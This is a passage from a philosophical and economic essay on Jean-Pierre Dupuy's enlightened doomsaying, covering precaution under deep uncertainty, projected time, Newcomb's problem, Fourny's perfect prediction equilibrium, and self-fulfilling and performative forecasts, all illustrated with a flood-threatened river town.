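She can also be unsure of the 1%. The payment breaks even at 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%, so she only has to judge whether the chance is higher than that. For the river town, where a levee costs 20 million euros and a flood would cost 400 million, the break-even chance over thirty years is 5%. Residents who disagree about whether the chance of a flood is 15% or 40% can still agree to build. This weakens the complaint about proportion, because people often know enough to choose a response without knowing the size of the danger.

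Now suppose that two experts give the householder chances of 0.5% and 1.5%, and she trusts them equally. Under Savage's theory she should average the two, which gives 1% again and the same decision. Dupuy and Grinbaum object to this step because it treats a guess about a probability like a measured frequency. They think precaution then becomes "little more than a glorified version of cost-benefit analysis". They also cite experiments in which people treat known and unknown chances differently. People in those experiments depart from Savage's theory, but the theory could still be good advice.

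Dupuy and Grinbaum imagine a government that adopts very strict policies now for the sake of a rosy future. They allow that this may well be the plan with the highest expected utility, but they object that voters in a democracy would be unlikely to accept the hardship. At this point they are disputing whether the calculation will persuade anyone, and no longer whether it is correct. Only Jonas's moral objection goes further, holding that it is irresponsible to calculate at all when so much is at stake.

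### Catastrophic tails and deep uncertainty

Economists have their own version of Jonas's worry. Suppose the householder faces a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros, a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000, a 0.01% chance of losing a million, and so on. Each possibility adds 100 euros to her expected loss. The total therefore depends on how many she includes, and the rare disasters she knows least about count as much as the common ones. The American economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change may be like this. Under certain assumptions about the spread of possible outcomes and the value of avoiding ruin, the expected benefit of protecting the future has no upper limit. William Nordhaus, another American economist, replied that this result holds only under special conditions. If losses can't exceed some maximum, for instance, the total is finite.

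Weitzman's argument would justify very large sacrifices even by people who think the catastrophe unlikely, which Dupuy thought expected utility could not do. But Godard's objection to Jonas applies to Weitzman's argument too. Almost any action has some tiny chance of ending in disaster, so if remote possibilities carry unlimited weight, the calculation can no longer rank one action above another.

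Other economists no longer require a single probability. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule under which the decision-maker keeps a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable one. If the householder can say only that her chance of loss lies between 0.2% and 2%, her expected loss lies between 20 and 200 euros. The rule has her judge by the 200 euros, so she pays the 50. It restores the distinction between known and unknown chances that Savage had removed, and it still does not require her to believe that the loss will happen.

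Henry and Henry's *Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle* (2026), which first circulated in 2002, defines a non-precautionary planner as one who maximises expected utility but disregards any action whose consequences are scientifically ambiguous. They prove that, for a wide class of public preferences, such a planner makes worse choices than she could have. So economists can give precaution a distinct meaning, although the theorem does not establish how strict a planner should be. Tallon (2026), in *Discussion of "Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle"*, praises the two for defining scientific knowledge independently of what decision-makers want. His questions for further work include how to combine the preferences of people who face ambiguity and how to keep decisions consistent over time.

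A rival model by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich starts from the theory of savings, in which some prudent savers save more when their returns become less certain. They treat scientific uncertainty as the prospect of better information later, and show when that justifies more caution now. They assume that all scientific uncertainty shrinks with time. Godard thought this a strong assumption, and it conflicts with Dupuy's remark that research sometimes makes people less certain.

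Some researchers want to use precaution where they think calculation fails. The Chair Energy and Prosperity, a French research programme, presented a paper arguing that the financial risks of climate change are too uncertain for markets to price efficiently, and that financial authorities should therefore intervene now as a precaution. Whether or not the proposal is sound, it uses the precautionary principle in a way that does not reduce to weighing costs against benefits.

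### What is left for a fixed future to add

Catherine Larrère, a philosopher, and Raphaël Larrère, an agronomist and sociologist, think that people lose something by fixing on a single future. Their book *Le pire n'est pas certain* ("The worst is not certain", 2020) argues against the collapsologists. According to a review by the French Ministère de l'Agriculture, they accuse the collapsologists of describing the Earth as too complex to predict and then predicting one irreversible collapse. They also argue that past environmental crises have been local and have spread only partly and temporarily. In an interview with André (2020), they speak of catastrophes in the plural, which they say people can still avoid if they make ecology a political matter again.

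Dupuy shares their hostility to the collapsologists, and he can answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that he wants people to adopt a fixed future, not to predict one. The historical argument is harder for him to dismiss, because if most disasters are local and have precedents, the ordinary methods will cover most of them. But that argument is weaker for global disasters, since a series of local crises does not show that a global one cannot happen.

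Warnings, precaution and probabilities may not give people a common plan. Suppose everyone along the river accepts that the chance of a flood is 26%. The farmers upstream count on the 74% chance of staying dry and drain their marshes, the insurers prepare for a flood and withdraw their cover, and the council waits to see what the others do. All of them can defend their decisions with the same figure, but the town is no safer.

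Engineers already coordinate flood protection by setting a design flood, a water level that everyone builds to withstand. Nobody has to believe that the river will ever reach that level. A single picture of the flood that everyone took as given might also align people's plans, but coordination requires only agreement on what to prepare for. Dupuy also asks people to regard the catastrophe as fated. This stronger demand is justified only if it makes them willing to pay for the levee when a 26% chance of a flood and a design flood have not persuaded them.

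## Treating the future as fixed

To make sense of a fated catastrophe, Dupuy offers a different picture of time, in which there is only one future, as settled as the past. He recommends it as a way of thinking for people trying to avoid a catastrophe, and he tries to show that it is coherent. He does not claim that physicists have found time to be like this.

### One future and no unrealised possibilities

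Dupuy draws branching time, which he calls "occurring time", as a tree. The past is the trunk, which divides at each decision. One branch becomes actual, while the others remain things that could have happened. If the river town raises its levee and stays dry, it will always be true that it could have flooded. Preventing a disaster, in the ordinary sense, means moving it from the branches that may still become actual to the ones that never will.

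He draws projected time as a loop between the past and a single future. People react to the future they expect, and their reactions help produce the future that comes. Causes still run forwards, from what people do now to what happens later. The other half of the loop is people's anticipation of the future, which requires no signal travelling back from it. The loop closes only if their reactions bring about the future they anticipate. A forecast that meets this condition is a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct after people hear it and react to it.

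In projected time, an event that is in neither the present nor the future is impossible, so a flood that never comes was never possible. Dupuy concludes that "prudence can never take the form of prevention", because a prevented disaster is one that could have happened but did not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent disasters, and much of the later theory is meant to address it.

The idea that only what happens is possible goes back to Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of the fourth and third centuries BC. His Master Argument starts from two claims, that past truths can no longer be otherwise and that nothing impossible follows from what is possible. He concluded that nothing is possible unless it is true now or will be true. Dupuy says he had to find a new solution to this argument before he could work out projected time. Dupuy accepts Diodorus's conclusion, but he also holds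 that the past would have been different if the future were different, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that past truths can't be otherwise.

Dupuy argues that free will is compatible with a fixed future, although the two seem to conflict. He considers the sentence "John will pay back his debt tomorrow". Many philosophers say that it is neither true nor false today, because John is free to pay or not to pay. Dupuy thinks it is a logical fallacy to conclude from John's freedom that the future is unreal, though he admits that proving this takes hard philosophical work. Part of his case is that if the sentence is true today, it follows that John *will* pay, but not that he has to.

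Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, has developed Dupuy's ideas mathematically. Fourny's *Contingent free choice* (2019) distinguishes two meanings of "free choice". A choice is independently free if nothing in the past would have been different had the person chosen differently. It is contingently free if the person could have chosen differently, even though someone would then have predicted that choice. Projected time allows only contingent freedom.

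### Dependence without causation

Dupuy's claim about the past is only about counterfactual dependence, though it sounds like backward causation. One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. The philosopher Corry Shores, writing in Ankara, gives an example in *Diabolical Diagramming*. Getting to New York would take Shores at least several hours, so if Shores were in New York now, Shores could not have been in Ankara a second ago. Shores's earlier location therefore depends counterfactually on the present one, but nobody would say that the present location caused the earlier one.

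In 1992 Dupuy applied the distinction to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a choice that someone else has already predicted. A woman faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both. In Fourny's version, he has played the game a thousand times with other people and been right every time.

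Let *p* be the chance that the million is already in the opaque box. If she thinks that nothing she does now would change the contents, she expects 1,000,000*p* dollars from the opaque box alone and 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars from both, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. If she instead thinks that the predictor would have been right whichever choice she made, the opaque box alone gives her $1,000,000 and both boxes give her $1,000, so she should take only the opaque box.

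Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, compares this second line of thought with the two main theories of rational choice. In causal decision theory, the woman considers what would happen if she took each option, usually assuming that anything her choice cannot cause would stay the same, and she should take both boxes. In evidential decision theory, she treats her choice as evidence about what the predictor did, and she should take one. Fourny builds a third theory on Dupuy's distinction. In this theory, the woman also considers what would happen if she chose differently, but she doesn't assume that the prediction would have stayed the same. She should again take one box, and the calculations match those of evidential decision theory, but for a different reason. Fourny suggests imagining that the predictor simulates the woman's reasoning, so that she and the simulation reach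 the same conclusion, and that she can't tell which of the two she is.

This kind of reasoning needs more than a statistical link with the past. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If he had been right, a smoker's giving up would have been evidence that she had better genes, but it would not have changed them. Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, describes people who choose on such evidence as giving themselves a power over the past and watching themselves from outside. In Newcomb's problem the woman has a better reason to take one box, because the predictor was responding to how she would choose.

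### The game with Peter and Mary

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies the idea to a game of trust. Peter moves first. If he stops, both players get 0. If he trusts Mary, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1.

Game theorists usually solve such a game backwards. If Mary gets a turn, she betrays Peter because she prefers 2 to 1. Peter foresees this and stops because he prefers 0 to −1. Both get nothing, although both would have preferred (1,1).

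Fourny and colleagues assume instead that both players know from the start how the game will end, and that if it were going to end differently, they would have known that too. The players can then find the ending by elimination.

1. Suppose that both foresee betrayal, (−1,2). Peter would rather have 0 than −1, so he stops, and Mary never gets the chance to betray him. Foreseeing betrayal therefore keeps it from happening, which means that it cannot be the ending they correctly foresee. They rule it out.
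2. That leaves (0,0) and (1,1). Peter prefers 1 to 0, so he trusts Mary.
3. Cooperation is now the only ending left, so Mary cooperates and both get 1.

Peter has no reason to stop if he expects (1,1), so foreseeing this outcome does not prevent it. Fourny and colleagues call it the perfect prediction equilibrium. They compare betrayal to a time traveller who kills his grandfather and so is never born to make the journey. The players rule out betrayal because Peter would stop if he foresaw it, and this reasoning holds even though he never actually stops.

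The argument is weakest at Mary's turn, when Peter has already trusted her and betrayal would give her 2 instead of 1. She is like the woman in Newcomb's problem if the opaque box were glass and she could see the million inside. Fourny and colleagues reply that if Mary were going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and stopped, so she would not be having a turn. This shows that betrayal is incompatible with Peter's always predicting correctly, but Mary may still be able to betray him, in which case his prediction was wrong. The theory therefore describes people who treat their own choices as foreseeable, and Fourny and colleagues reasonably suggest that it fits people who keep their promises.

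Ordinary backward reasoning has its own difficulty in a longer game. A referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns either to take the pot and end the game or to leave it and let it grow. By backward reasoning, the first player should take the first dollar. But the players reach this conclusion by asking what rational players would do late in the game, although rational players would never get that far. Fourny and colleagues avoid this by assuming rationality only at moves that the players reach. In their slightly modified version of the game, the players leave the pot until the end.

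### What has a proof and what does not

In 2000 Dupuy conjectured that games of this kind always have exactly one such outcome, called the perfect prediction equilibrium, and that it is Pareto-optimal. This means that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Fourny and colleagues proved both claims for finite games in which the players move in turn, can see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes, and in which chance plays no part. For Peter and Mary, this outcome is better for both than the outcome of backward reasoning, but that is not true of every game.

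Fourny extended the method to games in normal form, in which players choose without seeing each other's choices, by repeatedly ruling out any outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself by choosing differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Either player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so the method first rules out the outcomes that leave someone with 0. With only mutual cooperation and mutual defection left, cooperating guarantees 2, so mutual defection is ruled out too and mutual cooperation is the equilibrium. According to Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, games in normal form have at most one equilibrium under this method, and some have none.

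To illustrate Fourny's rule, suppose that two towns on opposite banks of a river must each buy flood pumps, which work properly only if both buy the same type. One town prefers type A and the other type B. A town gets a payoff of 4 if both buy the type it prefers and 3 if both buy the other type. If the pumps do not match, it gets 2 for having its preferred type and 1 for having the other.

- By buying its preferred type, each town can guarantee itself 2. This rules out the case in which each buys the type that the *other* prefers, since both would get 1.
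- A town that buys the type it likes less can now be sure of a match and a result of 3. This rules out the case in which each buys its own favourite and both get 2.
- Only matching pumps remain, so each town can guarantee itself 4 by buying its favourite. The first town therefore rules out a match on type B, and the second rules out a match on type A.

Both towns want matching pumps, but the assumption that they foresee each other's choices does not determine which type they should buy.

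The assumption about foresight is also very strong. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, calls it "outrageously unrealistic", but follows Dupuy in replying that the players need only believe that they all predict one another perfectly. This is enough if every player believes it, but if Peter does and Mary does not, he trusts her, she takes her 2, and he loses 1. In a group that relied on this belief, any member who did not share it could take advantage of the others.

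### A flood that will have happened

The town's flood is like betrayal in the game. If the residents predict it and raise the levee in response, it does not happen, so they cannot have predicted it correctly. The proofs therefore support organising around a wanted future, such as (1,1), and rule out organising around a feared one. Dupuy agrees that the catastrophe cannot simply be the fixed point, but he still needs people to believe in a future that includes it. His best-known remedy is to include it as a small residual chance of an accident.

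Shores first describes a simplified version of enlightened doomsaying, in which people regard the catastrophe as certain but do not give it a date. They can delay it but never cancel it, so they have to keep delaying it. Many people treat their own death this way and still look after their health. Dupuy cannot accept this version because people would still be fixing on the catastrophe itself, which he thinks is discouraging and inconsistent.

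In the fuller reconstruction, people treat a moment *after* the catastrophe as fixed. Shores calls this moment the fixed point, which here means a point in time, not a forecast. Let t1 be the present, t3 the fixed later moment, and t2 an unspecified time in between. At t1 the mayor tells the residents that by t3 the flood will necessarily have taken place. She speaks in the future perfect, as Anders's Noah did, and does not predict a flood on any particular day.

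The residents raise the levee, and t3 arrives without a flood. Dupuy avoids concluding that the mayor was wrong by indexing claims about what is necessary or possible to the time at which someone makes them. "The flood will necessarily have happened by t3" was true when the mayor said it at t1, and becomes false at t3. Dupuy compares this to an object that has a property until some moment, after which it is true that it *never* had the property. On this view, facts about what was necessary in the past can change, so a prediction can be true when made and still not come true.

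This removes the contradiction, but the same device would protect any failed prophecy of doom worded as a necessity, including a dishonest one. It also gives the residents less to fear. If they understand the device, they know that the mayor's statement can be true today and the streets can still be dry at t3, which they already knew from the ordinary view that several futures are possible.

Shores asks what happens once t3 has passed without a catastrophe. People would presumably have to fix a new moment further ahead, and after a few rounds they would have a record of predicted futures that did not happen alongside what did, which looks very much like branching time. If the fixed moment has no definite date, it is hard to see what the fuller version adds to the simplified one. Shores also asks why people who really adopted projected time should not fix a future *without* a catastrophe,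 since they could then perform only the actions that lead to it.

### If the flood is fated, why raise the levee?

Eagleton's Jonah thought his journey was pointless because God already knew how it would end. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument. In their example, a sick man is fated either to recover or not, so he may as well not call a doctor.

A fated result can still depend on what people do to bring it about. In *On Fate*, Cicero reports the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's reply that some events are fated together. It may be fated that a sick man recovers *by* calling a doctor, and then it is false that he would recover without one. Chrysippus also argued that even if Laius, the father of Oedipus, is fated to have a son, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman".

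Chrysippus's reply works well for a wanted future because it shows that effort can be part of how a fated event comes about. If it is fated that the town stays dry, the residents' work on the levee may be fated too, and the streets would not stay dry without it. The reply does not help with a feared future, because it does not show that effort can stop a fated event. If the flood is fated, then whatever lets the water in is fated with it, such as a low levee or a careless builder.

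Dupuy also rejects the point Chrysippus relied on. As Shores reports his view, the future in projected time does *not* depend counterfactually on the present. Dupuy too uses the example of Oedipus, who would have fulfilled the prophecy that he would kill his father and marry his mother whatever he or his parents had done. Yet Dupuy also says that the present causes the future, and Shores asks how both can be true. In some cases they can. A traveller whose train reaches the city by the northern line would also have got there by the southern line, so her route causes her arrival but makes no difference to whether she arrives. But if the town's flood is like her arrival, the water gets in with or without a higher levee, and the idle argument is correct.

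Peter and Mary's game does not have this feature. If Mary had been going to betray Peter, he would have stopped, and the game would have ended at (0,0) instead of (1,1). The ending is fixed in the sense that both players know it, but it still depends on their choices. Chrysippus's reply is compatible with a future of this kind, but not with that of Oedipus.

People who believe the future is fixed do not always conclude that effort is pointless. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save, worked harder because success reassured them that they were among the chosen. If he was right, belief in a fixed future can move people to great effort, but the Calvinists were working towards a future they wanted.

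### David Lewis and the closest world

Dupuy's account also depends on which counterfactual statements are true. The standard theory of these comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the closest possible world in which A happens. A world is closer the more it resembles ours. Fourny explains that two worlds are closer when they match over a larger region of space and time.

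To judge what would have happened if the council had voted against the levee, Lewis would normally imagine a world that matches ours until just before the vote and differs afterwards. The future then depends on the vote and the past does not, which is the reverse of projected time. Lewis knew that people sometimes reason from the present back to a different past, as Shores does about Ankara. He called this reasoning "backtracking", regarded it as a special case and gave it no place in his account of causation. On Newcomb's problem, he thought the woman should take both boxes.

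Fourny keeps Lewis's definition but changes which world counts as the closest. If the woman takes one box, the closest world in which she takes both is one in which the predictor foresaw that she would. That world matches the actual one in the predictor's accuracy but has a different past. Lewis's definition allows either ordering of worlds, so the choice between them has to depend on the case. In Newcomb's problem, a thousand correct predictions out of a thousand are a serious reason to hold the predictor's accuracy fixed.

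No such record supports the mayor's announcement, which she based on past river levels and rainfall. If the town had been going to stay dry, perhaps because of a run of mild winters, those measurements would have been the same and so would her announcement. Unlike the prediction in Newcomb's problem, her forecast therefore does not depend counterfactually on what happens later. The same is true of most forecasts of unprecedented disasters, since forecasters have no earlier cases to show that they predict reliably. Lewis's theory leaves projected time logically possible, but gives no reason to think that the town's past depends on its future.

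### A metaphysics that only has to be useful

Dupuy could accept all this, because he does not ask whether projected time is true. According to Shores, he requires a metaphysics to be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He appeals to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that scientists might choose a non-Euclidean geometry because it was convenient, not because it was truer than Euclid's.

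Some versions of projected time meet the requirement of consistency better than others. Fourny and colleagues prove that, in certain kinds of game, people can reason without contradiction about a single future that they all foresee. The version applied to catastrophe also requires statements about necessity whose truth changes with the date, and a future that people cause but cannot alter. Shores considers such statements consistent, but still asks how people could cause a future that does not depend on what they do.

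Usefulness is harder to establish, and the comparison with Poincaré helps less than it seems to. An engineer can use whichever geometry simplifies the calculations without believing anything about the shape of space. Enlightened doomsaying requires belief, because Dupuy's complaint is that people know about the danger but do not believe in it. If residents are told to regard the flood as fated because doing so is useful, they learn that the reason has nothing to do with the river. Some may believe it anyway, but neither Dupuy's arguments nor Fourny's theorems show that they would.

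Fourny suggests a more modest use that does not require anyone to believe that the future is fixed. Players who see that ordinary reasoning will leave them all worse off can work out what they would do if they foresaw one another perfectly, and then sign a contract to do it. Peter and Mary would agree on (1,1) and make betrayal a breach of contract. Towns along a river could use the same method to choose a joint plan, where it gives a result, and sign a contract that binds them to it.

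## Forecasts that stay true after they are announced

Fourny's players have to predict one another perfectly, which nobody can do. A public forecaster needs only a fixed point, which is a forecast that stays correct once it is public. In 1954 economists proved that one exists whenever the reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast leads to only a slightly different outcome.

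In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such forecasts were impossible in economics, because any forecast published with authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, concluded that they were possible for market prices. In the same year the American social scientist Herbert Simon concluded the same for elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting human affairs is getting a private forecast right, meaning one that nobody else hears.

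Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument with a drawing of a square. The distance along the bottom is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the height is the outcome after people have reacted to that forecast. The forecast and the outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct after everyone has heard it.

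### A reaction rule for the river town

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the river is more dangerous than before, and that without any warning the town has a 90% chance of a flood within thirty years. If the mayor announces a chance *p*, the residents strengthen the levee and the real chance becomes

0.9(1 − *p*)^*k*

where *k* measures how strongly they react. The rule is invented, and nobody has measured anything like it in a real town. The mayor's forecast is correct if the chance she announces is the chance that remains after the residents have done their work.

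If she announces that the flood is certain (*p* = 1), the residents react so strongly that the chance falls to zero. If she announces that it is impossible (*p* = 0), they do nothing and the chance stays at 90%. Both announcements are wrong for every positive value of *k*.

Exactly one forecast between them is correct, because the real chance falls steadily as the announced chance rises. For *k* = 1, *p* = 0.9(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.47. For higher values of *k*, *p* has to be found by trial and error. It is about 0.16 for *k* = 10 and about 0.03 for *k* = 100. The figure for *k* = 10 checks out because 0.84 to the tenth power is about 0.175, and 0.9 times that is about 0.16.

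The residents who learned of the consultants' brief found no forecast that would stay true because they considered only two, flooded streets and dry streets, and announcing either would make it false. If the mayor can announce a probability instead, she can tell the truth and say openly that she wants people to act on it. The residents know that the 16% chance of flooding depends on their continuing to work, and that it would be much higher if they stopped.

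### When people act only above a threshold

Real reactions are often not continuous. A council votes yes or no, and a doctor may treat only patients whose risk exceeds a set figure. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that outcomes commonly jump when decision-makers compare a prediction with a threshold. Some critics, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), hold that continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the theorems of 1954 hardly ever apply.

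Suppose the council will raise the levee if the mayor announces at least a 10% chance of a flood, and not otherwise. The real chance is 90% without the higher levee and 1% with it. Any forecast she announces will be wrong, because a forecast below 10% leaves the chance at 90% and a forecast of 10% or more reduces it to 1%.

A threshold does not always have this effect. If the higher levee still left a 20% chance of a flood, the mayor could announce 20%, the council would build, and her forecast would be right. The problem arises when the measures work so well that the remaining danger would not have justified them, as is often the case with successful prevention.

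Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing their forecasts partly at random. Suppose that many towns have the same threshold, and that a forecaster announces 10% to nine-tenths of them and 9.9% to the rest. Her average announcement is about 10%, and so is the average chance of a flood (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%). But sorting the towns by announcement shows that those told 10% had a 1% chance of a flood, while those told 9.9% had a 90% chance. The forecasts are accurate only under checks that treat nearly equal announcements nearly alike.

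This does little to help a single town, because it gets only one announcement, and that may be the one that leaves the levee low. The same is true of the one-time events that concern Dupuy and Grinbaum.

Continuous behaviour by individuals may not guarantee that a correct public forecast exists for a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets in which people trade under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

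### Swings between alarm and calm

A correct forecast may exist but be hard to find. Suppose that *k* is 10. A forecast of 16% would then be correct, but the mayor doesn't know the rule. She announces 20%, the residents react, and her engineers find that the real chance is now 10%. She announces 10%, the residents relax, and the chance rises to 33%. She keeps announcing the engineers' latest figure, so her next forecasts are 33%, 2%, 75%, almost zero and 90%. After that, they alternate between almost zero and 90% for ever.

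The philosopher Roger Buck thought Grunberg and Modigliani were describing a forecaster who corrects herself in this way and eventually catches up with the public. They replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood the theorem. It concerns whether a correct forecast exists, and a series of corrected forecasts need not lead to it.

The mayor can reach 16% by revising more gradually. If she moves only a quarter of the way towards the engineers' figure each time, she announces 20%, then 17%, then 16%, and stays there. She could also start at 50% and halve the figure until it is too low. The real chance turns out to be far lower than 50% after that announcement, so she tries 25%, which is also too high. When she announces 12.5%, the real chance is 24%, so the answer lies between 12.5% and 25%, and she tries the midpoint next. Both methods assume that her engineers can work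 out the new chance after every announcement. They can calculate it for a flood within thirty years, but for a collapse of the climate they would partly be guessing.

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name performative prediction. They call a prediction performative if publishing or using it changes what it predicts. For example, a lender who refuses loans to people with low credit scores changes how those people's finances develop. If the lender then fits a new model to the new data and uses it, people's finances change again. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so that retraining gives the same model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that if a forecaster's score is highest only when she reports the true probabilities, a performatively stable forecast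 is the same thing as a fixed point.

Repeated retraining is sure to settle if

*ρ* = *Lβ*/*γ* < 1.

*L* is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. *β* measures how much a shift in the data changes the direction in which the model should be corrected, and *γ* measures how sharply the model's errors grow as it moves away from the best fit. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *ρ*.

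If the mayor judges her forecasts by squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, and *ρ* is the steepest slope of the reaction rule, 0.9*k*. For *k* = 1, *ρ* is 0.9, so her announcements settle, but slowly. Starting from 20%, she needs about 32 revisions to come within one percentage point of the correct 47%. For *k* = 10, *ρ* is 9, so the announcements are no longer guaranteed to settle. They could still do so, since a steep slope far from the correct forecast may do no harm. Here they do not, because the slope at the correct forecast is about 1.9 and small errors nearly double with each revision.

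The condition is easier to meet if the danger depends only partly on the forecast. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), when a fixed share of the outcome does not respond to the forecast, *ρ* shrinks in proportion. With *k* = 10, the mayor's announcements are guaranteed to settle only if less than a ninth of the town's danger depends on what she says. In that case, her warnings could do little to reduce the danger.

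Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, regard the condition as unrealistic for many uses, because decisions based on thresholds violate it. They show that there is always a random mixture of models that is stable on average, however people react. Their method also finds such a mixture after trying fewer models. Each further digit of accuracy takes roughly the same number of extra trials, whereas under earlier methods each digit multiplied the number. If *ρ* is at most 1, the average of a suitably chosen mixture is itself a stable model. This fails when reactions are abrupt, as in the towns with a threshold. The average announcement there is 10%, but announcing 10% to every town would leave them all with a 1% chance.

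### What the forecaster has to know

The mayor could find the correct forecast in one step only if she knew the reaction rule, including how far the residents believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that under Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem the correct forecast is different for every degree of belief. Suppose that *k* is 10 and the mayor announces 16%, which would be correct if the residents fully believed her, but they think she exaggerates and halve the figure. They react as if she had said 8%, and the real chance is 39%. If she had known that they would halve her figure, she could have announced the correct one, about 24%.

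*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) covers the same problem for forecasters who advise a policymaker. If they know exactly how the policymaker will react, they can fully correct for the reaction, and their forecasts are right on average. In general, however, their forecasts are biased, and the size of the bias depends on how strong and variable the reaction is.

Palacio-Vera argues that a forecaster can sometimes do without knowing how many people believe the forecast, depending on how people respond to one another. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid the road they expect others to take are hermits, while depositors who join a run on a bank are trackers. In his model, both kinds revise their expectations after each mistake. If a group has enough hermits, it settles on one outcome, and a public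 forecast can be correct even if the forecaster lacks this knowledge. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a trusted forecaster can make almost any forecast come true, and her main problem is credibility.

Some residents may pay for a levee because they fear that too few others will. The invented rule describes a town of such people, who pay less when the forecast is less alarming. Other residents may pay only if their neighbours do, and in a town of these people, a forecast that nobody will pay may prove correct because everybody believes it.

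### Correct forecasts and good ones

An accurate forecast may not be the best one to publish. Suppose a respected forecaster gives a bank a 50% chance of failing, half its depositors panic, and the bank then does have a 50% chance of failing. If she had given it no chance of failing, the depositors would all have stayed calm and the bank would have survived. Both forecasts are correct once published, but the depositors would much prefer the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the evidence these forecasts produce never contradicts them. Perdomo proves a stronger result, that forecasts can pass every continuous test of calibration and still explain none of the differences between cases.

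The mayor has only one correct forecast, 16%, but she could deliberately announce a false one. With *k* = 10, if she announced a 50% chance, the residents would react so strongly that the real chance would fall below one in a thousand. Her forecast would be hundreds of times too high, but the town would be far safer than if she had announced 16%. In the same way, Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed saved the city and so proved false.

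If the residents learn that she exaggerates, they will discount what she says next time. They may also have paid for more protection than they wanted. These are reasons for her to be accurate, but they must be weighed against the lives that the exaggeration might save. The 1954 theorems do not show that the town should accept the level of danger at the fixed point.

### Dupuy's accident

Dupuy bases his own solution on projected time, where the catastrophe itself can't be the fixed point. He concludes that if fear of the catastrophe worked perfectly, it would remove its own source. So the fear must work imperfectly, and the future must contain the catastrophe as an accident, which is why he adds "barring an accident" to the negative version of the planners' formula.

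Dupuy gives the accident a residual weight, ε, which is very small but never zero. Because there is a probability ε that deterrence fails, he writes, it works with probability 1 − ε. In branching time this would be a tautology, since the two probabilities always add up to one, but he means that the small weight on failure *makes* success possible. If ε were zero, nobody would have anything to fear, and deterrence would no longer work. In his view, the future contains both the accident and its absence until it arrives, and they are not two paths of which people will take one. He compares the accident to a slip of the pen in a text already written.

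It is unclear what kind of quantity ε is. In the climate article, Dupuy and Grinbaum say that the catastrophe has a "vanishing, non-zero weight" in the future, which is "not the objective probability of the catastrophe" and has nothing to do with how often such events happen. In his Stanford talk of the same year, Dupuy calls ε a probability, though he does not call it objective. He says that ε and 1 − ε behave like the probabilities of quantum mechanics, and he describes the future as a superposition of the catastrophe and its absence. The comparison does not reconcile the two accounts, because physicists test quantum probabilities by repeating a measurement and counting how often each result occurs, while in the climate article the weight has nothing to do with frequencies.

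The invented reaction rule gives much the same result with an ordinary probability and an open future, rather than a single fixed one. However strongly the town reacts, the correct forecast is never zero, because announcing zero would bring back the 90% danger. With *k* = 1,000, the forecast is still about 0.5%. The town is safe 99.5% of the time *because* residents respond to the remaining 0.5% risk, which is Dupuy's claim about ε and 1 − ε.

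The rule also explains his remark that everything changes at ε = 0. Suppose a town reacts so strongly that announcing any chance above zero makes it perfectly safe. The chance is then 90% if the mayor announces zero and zero if she announces anything else, so she has no correct forecast, for the same reason as the mayor whose council acted on a threshold. Dupuy's fear that removes its own source is this extreme case. He avoids the problem by making the reaction slightly imperfect, which is enough to restore a fixed point.

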